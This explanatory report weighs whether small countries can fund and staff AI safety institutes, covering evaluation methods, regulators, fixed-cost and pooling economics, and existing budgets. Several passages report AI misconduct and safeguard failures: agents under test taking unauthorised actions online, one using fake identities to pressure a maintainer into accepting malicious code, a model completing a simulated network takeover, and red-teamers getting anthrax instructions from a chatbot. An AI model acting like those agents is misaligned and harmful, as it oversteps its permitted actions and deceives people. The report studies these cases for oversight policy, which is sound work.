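# Can Small Countries Sustain Their Own AI Safety Institutes?

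## What AI safety institutes do and which of their costs are fixed

An AI safety institute is a technical public body that tests advanced AI systems and advises its government on the risks they pose. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, Japan followed in February 2024, and by November 2024 ten governments (counting the European Union as one) had formed an international network. Germany decided in June 2026 to set up an institute. Most of these bodies belong to large or rich countries. A country with few people, a small public budget or few AI specialists finds it harder to run one, because much of what an institute pays for costs the same whether it serves five million people or three hundred million.

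### How an institute tests a model

The central activity is evaluation, which means testing what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. The British institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, listed the main techniques in a 2024 paper (AI Safety Institute, 2024). Staff give a model sets of questions and score the answers automatically. In red-teaming, experts try to get dangerous help from the model. In "human uplift" studies, researchers check whether people do better at a harmful task with the model than with existing tools such as a search engine. In agent tests, the model gets software tools and a long task to carry out by itself.

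One example of a safety institute's work is a 2026 test of Mythos Preview, a model from the American developer Anthropic. The AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated company network that staff built and a 32-step attack on it, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. They estimated that the attack would take a human about 20 hours. They gave the model access to the network and directed it to attack ten times. It completed the attack three times and averaged 22 steps; the next best model averaged 16. The network had no active defenders, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had access to them, but said it could not tell whether well-defended systems would withstand an attack.

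*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) compares the British, American and Japanese institutes and identifies three functions, all tied to evaluation: research, standards and cooperation. The research is mostly into how to measure dangerous capabilities and how to argue that a given system is safe in a given setting. Standards include guidelines and test protocols that companies and other public bodies can follow, such as the American institute's draft guidance on the misuse of powerful models. Cooperation links governments, developers and academics. For example, when Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, the American institute also received the evaluation.

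The tasks that institutes take on vary a good deal. When Araujo and his co-authors wrote, only Britain had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. Japan planned to incorporate evaluations done by partner institutes and had announced that its institute would do no research and development. The British and Japanese institutes need very different budgets, so a cost estimate for an AI safety institute means little unless it specifies the institute's tasks.

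### Institutes and regulators

An institute tests and advises but usually cannot give orders. The British institute states that it is not a regulator, that it does not certify any system as safe, and that companies decide whether to release their models. It also has no legal power to make companies hand over their models, according to *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026). In *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, Wählisch (2026) considers this a weakness because the institute can find a danger but cannot make the developer delay a release or strengthen its safeguards, and it may lose access to the next model if it criticises too sharply. Araujo and colleagues see advantages in the same arrangement, since a body without powers can stay small and technical and avoid much of the politics. Germany has chosen the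 same arrangement, giving its institute a "purely non-regulatory mandate", according to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026).

Regulators have powers that institutes lack. The European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act* explains that, under the EU's AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can obtain a provider's documentation, data sets and source code, call for corrective measures and impose penalties. These authorities check products already on sale, while notifying authorities appoint the independent assessors who examine high-risk systems before they reach the market.

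A small country may struggle to sustain either a safety institute or a regulator, but an EU member state must have a regulator. The law, set out in the European Commission's *Article 70*, requires every member state to have at least one notifying authority and one market surveillance authority, with enough permanent staff who understand AI, data and computing, data protection, cybersecurity, fundamental rights, health and safety, and the relevant standards and law. It gives no staff numbers, but Malta needs the same range of expertise as Germany.

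The Act reduces this burden by letting one body do both jobs and letting states use agencies they already have. The ADAPT Centre's *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?* found that 67% of the states it mapped spread enforcement over existing authorities, such as data protection agencies and financial supervisors. Estonia, Luxembourg and Malta, three of the Union's smallest members, gave the main role to a single body. That would make sense where specialists are scarce, although Spain and Germany, which are much larger, did the same. The European Commission alone enforces the rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind products such as ChatGPT, so a small member state can meet its legal duties without testing any of them.

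Even so, the start was slow. In *Enforcement of the AI Act*, Marcelin (2026) counted only eight of 27 national contact points on the Commission's list in March 2026, seven months after the deadline. The count alone does not show whether country size was the reason.

A regulator needs inspectors and lawyers, and its caseload grows with the number of companies, products and complaints in its territory, so part of its cost depends on the size of the country. An institute's workload depends on how many models developers release and how many dangers it looks for. Institutes also compete more directly with AI companies for staff. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) puts base pay for senior technical posts at $126,000 to $175,000 at the British institute and $52,000 to $109,000 at the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the rules on general-purpose models. The paper treats this gap as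 a barrier to hiring, because the AI Office has to evaluate models too.

### Fixed, stepped and variable costs

A fixed cost is money an organization must spend to do a task at all, however many people it serves. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes testing in detail but doesn't say what it costs, so one has to infer which costs are fixed from what the staff do and when.

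Much of an institute's cost comes before the first model arrives. Someone has to lead the institute and negotiate with developers over access, confidentiality and what it may publish. Security is a large expense because unreleased models are commercial secrets and the techniques for removing their safeguards are dangerous. The British institute regularly hires or assigns people to attack its own systems to find weaknesses, gives each group of staff only the information it needs, and uses code names for every main developer and every pre-release test. It also has priority access to national supercomputers, according to *Regulating AI Agents*. An institute that tested only one unreleased model a year would still need most of these arrangements, though on a smaller scale.

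Containment and monitoring are fixed costs, because an institute with five staff needs them as much as one with several hundred, and saving on them is risky. According to Wählisch, AI agents being tested at the British institute took unauthorised actions on the live internet in July 2026, and one of them tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project by using fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and was not actively monitoring it.

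Test suites are also a fixed cost, because preparing one takes the same effort whether the institute tests one model or twenty. The institute may receive a model only shortly before its public release, so it designs and reviews its tests and drafts the report's format in advance. Experts write the questions and marking schemes. Staff then run the tests on models already available, and sometimes on human volunteers, to get a baseline for comparison.

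The test suites become too easy as models improve. No model could complete the institute's expert-level hacking puzzles before April 2025, but Mythos Preview solved 73% of them about a year later. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that a later version of the same model finished the 32-step attack in six out of ten attempts. By then the newest models had saturated the test environment, so its results could no longer separate the strongest ones. The institute has to build harder environments that include defenders. An institute that budgets for its tests as a one-off purchase will soon have nothing useful to run, and how often it must replace them depends on how fast developers improve their models.

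A new institute can reuse some of what others have built. The UK's AI Security Institute gives away Inspect, the software in which it writes its tests, and in June 2026 it began to release other parts of the research tools behind its evaluations. But it keeps details of its methods confidential so that nobody can rig the results. Tests that bear on national security also draw on secrets, and the UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* points out that only governments hold these. For the most sensitive tests, a new institute needs either its own experts or a partner that trusts it.

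Other costs rise in steps, with each risk area an institute adds. The British institute's early programme covered chemical and biological misuse, cyberattacks, effects on society, systems that act on their own, and the strength of safeguards. Each area needs its own core team and tests, because building a simulated company network and marking answers about pathogens require different specialists. The cost of each core team is fixed, however many models it examines. In February 2024 the institute had only two dozen researchers and relied on 22 partner organisations. One of them, the security firm Trail of Bits, broke a cyberattack down into separate tasks, which the institute then used to compare models with experts.

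The variable cost is what each further model adds. The British institute's pilot scheme has three tiers, and a worrying result in one leads to the next:

| Tier | What staff do | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Light | Automated tests across many areas | A few days; one to two weeks with checking and reporting |
| Standard | Manual work to draw out the model's full abilities, some expert red-teaming | One to two weeks |
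| Elevated | Full expert red-teaming, sometimes studies with human volunteers | Several weeks |

Computing is an additional cost. In the network attack, each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, so ten attempts could use up to a billion tokens for one test of one model. Performance was still rising at that limit, so a fuller measurement would have cost more. In 2024 the institute said it lacked the capacity to evaluate every released model and chose those it thought most likely to be dangerous.

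The yearly cost is roughly *C = F + aR + bM*, where *F* is the fixed base, *R* the number of risk areas, *M* the number of models, and *a* and *b* the cost of adding one more of each. This cost does not depend on population. In an invented example, the base is 6 million, each area adds 2 million and each model adds 200,000. An institute that covers three areas and tests five models then costs 13 million a year, which is 0.20 per person in a country of 65 million people and 10 per person in a country of 1.3 million. If the small country cuts back to one area and two models, it gives up most of the work but still pays 8.4 million, only about a third less.

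An institute is easier to sustain if its fixed costs are lower, and the obvious way to lower them is to share leadership, security and computing with an agency that already has them. Germany is not a small country, but it has taken this approach. Its institute started as a "nucleus" inside the federal cybersecurity office and the federal network regulator, and is to cover a wider range of subjects in a second phase.

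### What counts as small

A country's population determines how many taxpayers share the cost of an institute, and its public budget determines how large that cost is relative to other state spending. Neither measures how many people in the country could do the work. Population, budget and the number of qualified people often rise together, but they don't have to.

Singapore has about six million people and is one of the richest countries in the world. Araujo and colleagues list $37 million in set-up funding in 2022 for its Digital Trust Centre, which later became its AI safety institute, against $10 million for the American institute in 2024/25. The sums are not strictly comparable, since Singapore's money came before the centre took on its new role, and Araujo and colleagues could not tell whether it had become the same sort of body in practice. Still, Singapore has a small population but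 not a small public budget. A city-state can train only so many specialists in a year, whatever it is willing to pay, and probably has to attract the rest from industry or from abroad. Kenya, also a member of the international network, has roughly nine times Singapore's population but a much smaller public budget.

To sustain an institute, a small country must be able to pay for it and staff it, and the institute must be able to do useful work. Funding and staffing are already separate problems for regulators. Bloomberg Law's *EU AI Act Enforcement Hampered By Lack of Funding, Expertise* (2025) quotes Kai Zenner, an adviser in the European Parliament, who said at a conference that most member states were "almost broke" and were also losing technical staff to companies with far higher pay. This is one adviser's view, but a government that solved its funding problem would still have the staffing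 problem.

Useful work depends on things outside the institute's control, above all access to models. Britain has money and staff, but it still tests unreleased models only under voluntary agreements. After press reports that the White House had asked two American developers to hold new models back from British testers, Britain's AI minister said that anyone who relies on another's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. Some useful work needs no early access. In the AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, the members of the international network agree that safeguards may work differently across languages. A small country can test a public model in its own language, which larger institutes have little reason to do.

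The three questions require different evidence. Budgets help answer the first, while pay and the supply of specialists help answer the second. The third depends largely on what foreign companies and governments will allow and which tasks the institute chooses.

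## The economic theory of fixed costs, country size and sharing

The burden an institute places on a small budget depends on how many taxpayers share its cost. Economists have studied this problem for government as a whole, and the theory is simple enough to apply to a single public body. Alesina and Wacziarg (1998), in *Openness, Country Size and Government*, found that public consumption is a larger share of national income in smaller countries. However, Ram (2009), in *Openness, country size, and government size*, found little evidence of this after controlling for lasting differences between countries.

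### Cost per head

A country's yearly cost per person for a public service is

*C/N = F/N + v*

where *C* is the total cost, *N* the population, *F* the part of the cost that does not depend on population, and *v* the extra cost of serving one more person. Doubling the population halves *F/N* and leaves *v* alone. Schools are mostly *v*, since twice as many children need about twice as many teachers. An AI safety institute is almost entirely *F*, which here takes in its base, its risk areas and the models it tests.

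Alberto Alesina and Enrico Spolaore's 2003 book *The Size of Nations* weighs the savings from size against a drawback. According to a review from the Independent Institute, a big nation spreads its costs over more people but runs into a "one size fits all problem". Without that problem, one world government would be the cheapest arrangement for everything. *The Economics of Political Borders* (Spolaore, 2012) traces the problem to the nature of public goods, because everyone in a state shares the same laws and policies, whether they like them or not. The more varied the population, the more people get a policy some distance from what they wanted.

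Countries that share an institute face a milder form of this problem, because they pool one service and keep their own laws, taxes and foreign policy. Alesina, Spolaore and Wacziarg (2004), in *Trade, Growth and the Size of Countries*, cite European fisheries policy as a case where countries centralised one task because separate national rules would have led to overfishing. A shared institute still has to choose what to test. Estonia might want it to study attacks on online public services, while Iceland might care more about whether safeguards work in Icelandic.

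A hypothetical institute that employs 25 people at $200,000 each and spends $2 million a year on computing and another $2 million on security, legal work and management costs $9 million a year. The table uses rounded populations and rough figures for yearly government spending at all levels, which are accurate enough to show orders of magnitude.

| Country | Population | Cost per head | Government spending | Institute's share of spending |
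|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iceland | 390,000 | $23 | $15 billion | 0.06% |
| Estonia | 1.37 million | $6.60 | $19 billion | 0.05% |
| New Zealand | 5.3 million | $1.70 | $105 billion | 0.009% |
| United Kingdom | 69 million | $0.13 | $1.6 trillion | 0.0006% |

An Icelander would pay nearly 180 times as much as a Briton for the same institute. Yet it would cost only 60 cents of every $1,000 that Icelandic governments spend, or $1.20 if its budget doubled. Money alone doesn't rule out an institute in any of these four countries.

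An institute would take a larger share of public spending in a small country, which makes the decision to fund one harder to defend. If Britain devoted the same share to its institute as Iceland would, it would spend nearly $1 billion a year. An Icelandic finance minister could fairly ask what the country gets for committing that much of its budget, particularly when other governments publish many of their results.

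Cost becomes a barrier for microstates and poor countries. In a country of 40,000 people, about the size of Liechtenstein, the institute would cost $225 per person. A country with Estonia's population but a total public budget of $500 million would have to spend 1.8% of that budget on it. Lower local wages would reduce the cost a little, but computing sells at world prices and specialists can move abroad.

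### When pooling pays

Suppose $6 million of the $9 million goes on things several countries could share, such as tests, computing, secure premises and management. The other $3 million pays for work each government wants done at home. *F* now stands for only the $6 million.

If *K* countries of equal size share it, each pays *F/K* instead of *F*, and saves *F − F/K*, or *F*(1 − 1/*K*). Against this, each member bears a coordination cost *c*, which covers travel, negotiation, delay and time on the governing board. It also bears a loss *h*, because the shared institute fits its needs less well than its own would. Pooling is worth it for a member when

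*F*(1 − 1/*K*) > *c + h*

With eight members, each pays $750,000 a year and saves $5.25 million. Pooling is therefore worthwhile unless coordination and poor fit together cost a member more than it saves. Before coordination costs, Iceland's total bill would fall from $9 million to $3.75 million, or from $23 to under $10 per person.

Most of the saving comes from the first few partners. Each member saves $3 million in a group of two and $4.5 million in a group of four, but only $5.63 million in a group of sixteen. Adding a ninth member would save each of the original eight just $83,000 a year, which the cost of one or two extra rounds of negotiation could easily use up.

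This limits how large a pool should grow. If each extra partner costs every member *d* dollars a year in coordination and poorer fit, a member's net gain is highest when *K* is close to the square root of *F/d*. If *d* is $200,000, the best size is five or six members, and at thirty members the saving disappears. If the countries share a language and a legal tradition and *d* is only $50,000, the best size rises to about eleven. Nobody has measured *d* for an AI institute, so these sizes only illustrate how much the best size depends on it.

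A joint institute may also cost more to run than a national one, because it has to satisfy several governments. If its shared cost is 50 percent higher, at $9 million instead of $6 million, each of eight members still saves $4.88 million, but each of two members saves only $1.5 million. Two countries can therefore absorb much less extra cost than eight before sharing stops saving them money.

Voters or governments may reject a pool even when it would leave the members better off overall. Spolaore shows this with three equal regions, North, Centre and South, deciding whether to form a union. Each would save two thirds of the fixed cost (the formula above with *K* = 3). The Centre's preferred policy would win a majority vote because it lies between the other two, so North and South would each lose *h*.

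Leaving coordination costs aside, each member saves $4 million on the $6 million institute. If *h* is $5 million, the Centre gains $4 million while North and South each lose $1 million. Together the three gain $2 million, but North and South vote no. In general the union is worth forming whenever *h* is below *F*, but North and South accept it only when *h* is below two thirds of *F*. Alesina and Spolaore's *On the Number and Size of Nations* (1997) reaches a similar result in a more general model, in which the world ends up with too many countries unless there is a suitable scheme of redistribution.

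The Centre could buy the others' consent. If it paid in an extra $3.33 million and North and South received $1.67 million each, all three would be $670,000 better off. Spolaore doubts that such payments are easy to arrange. Nobody can observe *h* directly, so every member has a reason to exaggerate it. The payments may also go from poorer members to richer ones. And once a region has joined, the central government can break its promise. Some bargains therefore need an outside guarantee, such as the 1971 treaty between Italy and Austria over the German-speaking province of Bolzano.

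For a shared institute, the "centre" would probably be the host country, or whichever member's priorities shape the test programme. It could compensate the other members by guaranteeing testing time for their languages or systems. This promise is more credible than one made to a region inside a state, because a country can leave an institute far more easily than a region can secede. But an institute that may lose a fifth of its income next year because a member leaves will struggle to offer long contracts.

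#### Unequal members

Real partners differ in size, and how they divide the cost can determine whether the pool forms. Suppose Iceland, Estonia and New Zealand share the $6 million, and coordination and poor fit cost each of them $2 million. However they divide the payments, together they save $12 million and lose $6 million to these other costs, a joint gain of $6 million.

| Rule for sharing the $6 million | Iceland pays | Estonia pays | New Zealand pays | New Zealand saves |
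|---|---|---|---|---|
| By population | $0.33 million | $1.16 million | $4.50 million | $1.50 million |
| Equal shares | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $2.00 million | $4.00 million |
| Half equal, half by population | $1.17 million | $1.58 million | $3.25 million | $2.75 million |

If countries paid by population, New Zealand would stay out because it would save less than the $2 million that membership costs it. Equal shares give every country a gain of $2 million, but an Icelander would pay about $5 and a New Zealander 38 cents. The mixed rule also keeps all three countries in, and it spreads the burden more evenly per person than equal shares do. A much larger partner would be even harder to attract with savings. If Britain joined and paid by population, it would cover about 91% of the cost and save only about $560,000, so it would need another reason to join, such as influence over what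 the institute tests.

### Published results and free-riding

All of this assumes that a country which stays out of the pool would build its own institute. Many small countries would instead build none and read what other institutes publish.

That option exists because a published test result is a public good. *An Economic Theory of Alliances* (Olson and Zeckhauser, 1966) defines a good as collective if nobody can practicably keep non-payers from benefiting, or if an extra user takes little or nothing away from existing users. A published report meets both conditions. Once the British institute had published its results for Mythos Preview, Estonian officials could read them free of charge, at no loss to Britain.

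Olson and Zeckhauser imagine a military alliance between two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis, each of which would buy some defence if it stood alone. In the alliance, each also benefits from the other's forces. If both kept up their original spending, each would have more defence than it was willing to pay for at the margin, so both cut back. Ignoring income effects, they stop cutting only when Big Atlantis supplies what it would have bought alone and Little Atlantis supplies nothing.

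An invented example shows the same process with AI tests that cost $100,000 each. Each test is worth less than the one before because the institute does the most useful tests first. The first test is worth $190,000 to a large country, and the value falls by $10,000 with each further test, so the country would run ten on its own. The first test is worth $105,000 to a small country, and the value falls by $5,000 each time, so it would run two on its own. Once the large country has published the results of ten tests, an eleventh is worth only $55,000 to the small country, so it runs none.

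The small country saves money, but both countries would be better off if they ran fourteen tests instead of ten. The eleventh test would cost $100,000 and be worth $145,000 to the two of them together, and the joint value of each further test stays at or above $100,000 up to the fourteenth. Olson and Zeckhauser's remedy is to share the cost of extra units in proportion to each member's benefit. In this example, the large country would pay 60% of each test and the small one 40%, and both would then want fourteen.

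Olson and Zeckhauser's evidence came from 14 NATO members in 1964. Members with higher total national income tended to spend a larger share of it on defence. The United States spent 9% and Luxembourg 1.7%, and the rank correlation was 0.49. This is moderate support from a small sample in a single year, and Portugal was an exception, spending 7.7%. Olson and Zeckhauser give Portugal's war in Angola as an example of a national purpose unrelated to the alliance. Such private benefits weaken free-riding, because a country will pay for benefits that only it receives. Critics summarised by E-International Relations add that big spenders gain influence over their allies and orders for their own arms industries.

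An institute also has private benefits. It provides a government with advisers to call at short notice and people who can take part in technical talks abroad. The larger these benefits are, the less a small country should rely on free reports.

Small countries can also free-ride on each other, which is riskier when no large country has already done the work. The University of Warwick's *Burden Sharing in Alliances* models two countries that would each get a benefit *B* from an effort costing *C*. If they split the cost, each ends up with *B − C*/2. If one pays alone, it gets *B − C* and the other gets all of *B*. If a $6 million test programme were worth $4 million to each of two neighbours, sharing the cost would leave each $1 million better off, but a country paying alone would lose $2 million. Each would therefore wait for the other, and neither would get the programme. If it were worth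 $8 million to each, one would have reason to go ahead alone.

The case for sharing some of this work internationally is strong because the risks cross borders too. Ho, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *International Institutions for Advanced AI*, argue that national rules may fail to manage the risks even at home, because people can use AI products from abroad and be harmed by misuse and accidents abroad. Among other institutions, they propose an AI Safety Project that would give leading researchers computing power and access to advanced models, citing the physics laboratory CERN as a precedent. They also warn that the project might not get enough access to models and might draw safety researchers away from the companies where they are most useful.

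For a single small country, free-riding makes sense when a larger institute would run the tests anyway, publishes them in time and in usable detail, and studies risks that seem similar in both countries. Suppose the shared tests are worth $4 million a year to the country, and foreign reports already give it $3 million of that value for free. Compared with having no tests, running its own $6 million programme would leave it $2 million worse off. Joining an eight-country pool would leave it $2.25 million better off, after paying $0.75 million for its share of the programme and losing $1 million to coordination and poor fit. Relying on the free reports is better than either option, but if foreign institutes published less and the free value fell to $1 million, the pool would become the best choice.

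AI testing differs from the NATO model in this dependence on publication. Olson and Zeckhauser found that small allies had the stronger bargaining position, since a large country couldn't credibly threaten to leave them undefended. But a large country can easily withhold a test report, and the result is then no longer a public good. Alesina and colleagues point out that a larger ally may protect a small one but extract some compensation, directly or indirectly. Similarly, a country that relies on another's reports may later have to give something in return.

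### Test suites wear out

The fixed cost would matter less if a country paid it once. But besides tests that models have outgrown, such as the British network attack, an institute has to replace any whose answers leak into training data or that turn out to be faulty. If a test suite costs *T* to build and stays useful for *L* years, it adds *T/L* to the yearly fixed cost:

*F = F₀ + T/L*

where *F₀* is everything else in the shared cost. Say *F₀* is $5 million and a suite costs $3 million. If the suite lasts three years, *F* is the $6 million used above. If it lasts one year, *F* rises to $8 million, and if it lasts six months, to $11 million. The saving from an eight-member pool rises with it, from $5.25 million to $9.63 million each. Faster AI progress therefore makes a national institute more expensive and pooling more attractive.

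A mathematics test from 2026 shows how quickly this can happen. The research organisation Epoch AI built it from 68 unsolved problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that in the first run, on September 1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the problems and four other models solved none.

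Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) records that people and AI systems had solved 17 of its 68 problems by October 29. The test still worked at that point, because no model that Epoch AI had evaluated had training data recent enough to contain the solutions. For later models, Epoch AI can drop the solved problems and compare all models on the rest. This keeps the comparison fair but shrinks the test, to 51 problems if a model's training data covers all the solutions so far. Many of the solutions came in one OpenAI release of more than 700 proofs, so the first two months are a poor guide to how long the remaining problems will stay unsolved.

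Running the test cost little compared with the $2 million computing budget in the example. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, about what it would cost for one model to use the full $300 allowed on each of the 68 problems. Epoch AI then gave GPT-6 Astra larger budgets and more attempts, which brought the total above $220,000. Tests of dangerous abilities may cost more.

People cost more than computing in at least one of Epoch AI's other tests. The *FrontierMath* page on the Open Problems set lists payment to mathematicians as the main cost, because writing the problems and the programs that check the answers takes a lot of labour. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) reports that two problems were dropped from that set in July 2026 because their checking programs did not recognise correct solutions reliably enough.

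Marking by hand avoids faulty checkers but makes each new model expensive to test. Adamczewski and Bloom describe a project called First Proof, in which thirty expert referees marked 39 submissions, with two or three referees on each. They would have to repeat this work for every new model. Lean makes most of that expense a fixed cost, since someone has to write each problem in formal language only once and the computer does the checking after that.

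Shared materials lowered this fixed cost considerably. Epoch AI took 50 of its 68 formal statements from a free library that Google DeepMind maintains, and used the British institute's Inspect to build the software that runs the models. Epoch AI charges for access to its own Open Problems checkers, however, and OpenAI is the only buyer so far.

The risk that test answers will leak gives institutes another reason to keep their tests confidential. The more they restrict their best tests to partners, the less a country gets from free-riding and the more it gains from joining a pool.

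### What a country has to know for itself

The case for sharing depends on one institute's knowledge being useful in another country. Some of that knowledge is local, such as how a model behaves in Estonian or which ministries have connected it to their records. Some is tacit, meaning that people learn it by doing the work and cannot fully write it down. If most of what a government needs is local or tacit, the loss from poor fit is large and pooling may not be worthwhile.

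The Erdős results show why a reader needs some of this know-how. In the official run, with one attempt per problem and a $300 limit, GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Across all attempts it solved five problems, or 7%, though it solved one of them in only two of four tries. Adamczewski and Bloom add that a model might find a correct argument but fail to translate it into Lean, so the score may understate its mathematical ability. An official who has never run such a test could easily mistake 3% for a fixed property of the model, but the score also depends on the budget and the format.

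This is a good argument for having experts at home, but a weaker one for building a whole institute there. Staff can gain the tacit knowledge by working at a shared institute for a year or two, then bring it home. Testing public models locally requires people who know the language and the country's systems, but not a secure laboratory.

The earlier example set aside $3 million a year for work within the country. A team of four would cost $1 million, including $200,000 for computing. If that were enough, Iceland's total bill as one of eight members would fall from $3.75 million to $1.75 million, or about $4.50 a head, before coordination costs.

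## What existing institutes spend and how many people they employ

The hypothetical 25-person institute above would cost $9 million a year. Canada and Australia, which each have tens of millions of people, budget less than that for their institutes. The American centre gets about $9 million, and Britain spends roughly nine times as much.

Where a government announced a total for several years, the table below shows the yearly average. Populations, GDP and exchange rates are rounded, and a dash means the figure is missing.

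| Country | Population | Yearly budget | Per head | Per $1 million of GDP | Staff | Form and host |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | 69 million | £60 million ($80 million), from 2026-27, before the October 2026 increase | $1.16 | $20 | Over 100 technical staff (2025-26) | Unit of central government |
| United States | 342 million | Up to $10 million (fiscal 2026) | $0.03 | $0.30 | About a dozen (2024) | Centre within the national standards agency |
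| Canada | 41 million | C$10 million ($7 million), five-year average | $0.17 | $3 | – | Unit of a government department |
| Australia | 28 million | A$7.5 million ($5 million), four-year average | $0.18 | $3 | – | Unit of the industry department |
| Singapore | 6 million | – (set-up funding of $37 million in 2022) | – | – | – | Existing research centre with a new role |
| Japan | 123 million | Unclear in 2024 | – | – | – | Body under the government's science and technology council |
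| South Korea | 52 million | – | – | – | – | Part of a public research institute |
| France | 69 million | Unclear in 2024 | – | – | – | Federation of existing public bodies |
| India | 1.46 billion | – | – | – | – | Government hub with universities around it |
| Kenya | 57 million | – | – | – | – | – |

Araujo and colleagues compiled the American staff number, Singapore's set-up funding, Japan's host body and the budget entries for Japan and France in October 2024, so this information is old for such a new field. The European Union is not included because its AI Office also regulates the whole European market. The office's €46.5 million in set-up funding was about ten cents per EU inhabitant.

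Staff figures are even harder to find than budgets. The annual report of DSIT, the British science and technology department, says that the country's institute grew to more than 100 technical staff in 2025-26. A New York Times article carried by The Indian Express gives a total of roughly 100 employees. The two figures are hard to reconcile unless the institute has almost no managers or administrators. By either count, the British institute is several times larger than the American one was in 2024.

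The total is a poor guide to how many people a single task needs. The same article describes four experts at the British institute who got a chatbot to explain how to make anthrax by using a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated questions. The institute's red team also broke through the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. A small country could pay four people, but it would find it harder to provide the support those four had, including the algorithm, colleagues from the intelligence services and companies willing to act on the results.

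### The British and American figures

Press reports give several sums for the British institute, covering different periods. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* reports that the government allotted it £240 million in June 2025, as part of £2 billion for AI. According to Highways Magazine, the £2 billion covers 2026-27 to 2029-30. Spread evenly over those four years, the institute's share is £60 million a year.

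An opinion column in Mint gives the British institute's annual budget as about £66 million. That figure and the £240 million probably describe much the same money, although the column treats them as separate. Dudley-Nicholson's *AI on a budget* puts the institute's budget at A$120 million a year, or about £60 million.

The New York Times article says the institute is "backed by" £360 million but doesn't give a period. The £240 million and the £100 million that the government committed to the institute's forerunner in 2023 add up to £340 million. The £360 million therefore looks like a total since 2023, including about £20 million from elsewhere.

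The £360 million does not include the further £120 million that the government has since promised, and it is a coincidence that £240 million plus £120 million is exactly £360 million. The New York Times article appeared while Keir Starmer was still prime minister, before the new promise, which The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* dates to 24 October 2026. Professional Security's *Budget comments* (2026) confirms that the extra money was in the Budget a few days later.

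The £120 million would raise the institute's budget to about £100 million a year if it were spread over the three financial years from 2027-28, or to £180 million for one year if the institute spent it all in that year.

The AI Security Institute's yearly spending is hard to find in official accounts. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* puts AI under the same heading as broadband, telecoms research and the media regulator Ofcom. That heading had £108.4 million for running costs and £238.3 million for investment, which is far too broad to check the £60 million figure against. The institute also passes some of its money on to others, and counts more than £15 million in grant funding as part of its research.

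Congress allocated $10 million to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, as the American institute is now called, according to a letter to Congress from Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups. The money is part of $55 million for AI work at the center's parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

Federal Budget IQ quotes looser wording from the congressional agreement. NIST must spend "no less than" $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which "up to" $10 million is to expand its AI efforts through the centre. NIST could therefore give the centre less than $10 million. It could presumably also lend the centre staff or computing paid for from the other $45 million. An estimate of $15 million would fit the agreement if it included $5 million of such help.

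These figures depend heavily on which spending is counted. If all $55 million counted, American spending would rise from 3 cents per person to 16, almost the same as Canada's and Australia's. Britain has also placed related work outside its institute. The 2026 Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate incidents involving rogue AI agents.

### Whether budgets follow population

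Only four of the ten countries have a usable yearly budget figure. From most to least populous, they are the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. The order by budget is the same, except that Britain comes before the United States. The rank correlation between population and budget is therefore 0.8, but four of the 24 possible orderings would give a value at least that high, so chance alone would produce one about one time in six. The ordinary correlation, which uses the amounts themselves, is about −0.2, because the United States has by far the most people but spends an eighth of what Britain does.

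There is no good evidence that budgets follow population. Excluding Britain's, the other three budgets are all between $5 million and $10 million, although the United States has twelve times as many people as Australia. Budgets would be roughly this similar if the institutes did the same work and nearly all of its cost were fixed. They would also be this similar if the three governments had each picked a modest sum without costing the work in detail.

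Britain's budget is better explained by its government's aim to test the most advanced models across many risk areas, and it paid for the staff to do so. Singapore also seems to have spent heavily for its size. If its $37 million had to last five years, that would be $7.4 million a year, or $1.20 per person, which is close to the British figure. Canada spends about the same amount a year but has nearly seven times as many people as Singapore.

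The sample is also biased towards success. It includes only governments that wanted to be involved in AI safety, and would omit any country that worked out the cost and gave up. Singapore, the smallest country in it, is rich. The ten cases therefore cannot show whether Estonia or Iceland could keep an institute going, let alone a poor country of their size.

The institutes are too new for anyone to know which will last. The oldest date from November 2023, and Australia announced its own two years later.

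### Australia

Australia joined the international network as a founding member in November 2024, a year before it announced an institute. At the time, its government planned instead to create a permanent advisory body with members from civil society, industry and universities. This body would have followed a temporary AI Expert Group, which started work in early 2024 and advised on mandatory safeguards for high-risk uses of AI.

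The 2024-25 budget set aside A$21.6 million for the advisory body and, according to Startup Daily's *Albanese government scraps AI advisory board plan* (2025), for reshaping the existing National AI Centre. The advisory body's share is therefore unknown, and comparing the full sum with the later institute's budget would be misleading.

About a year and a half after that budget, the industry department told the Senate that appointments to the body would not go ahead. It said it would rely on "existing mechanisms and targeted consultations" and on the new AI Safety Institute. A spokesperson for the industry minister, Tim Ayres, called this "a more dynamic and responsible approach". The government had also decided against the safeguards the expert group had recommended, and its National AI Plan of December 2025 relied on existing laws.

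The institute gives the government its own staff to test AI systems, while the advisory body it displaced would have given outsiders a permanent role in advising the government. The opposition's industry spokesman, Alex Hawke, called the change a "kick in the teeth" for business. David Pocock, an independent senator, wanted ministers to listen more to independent researchers.

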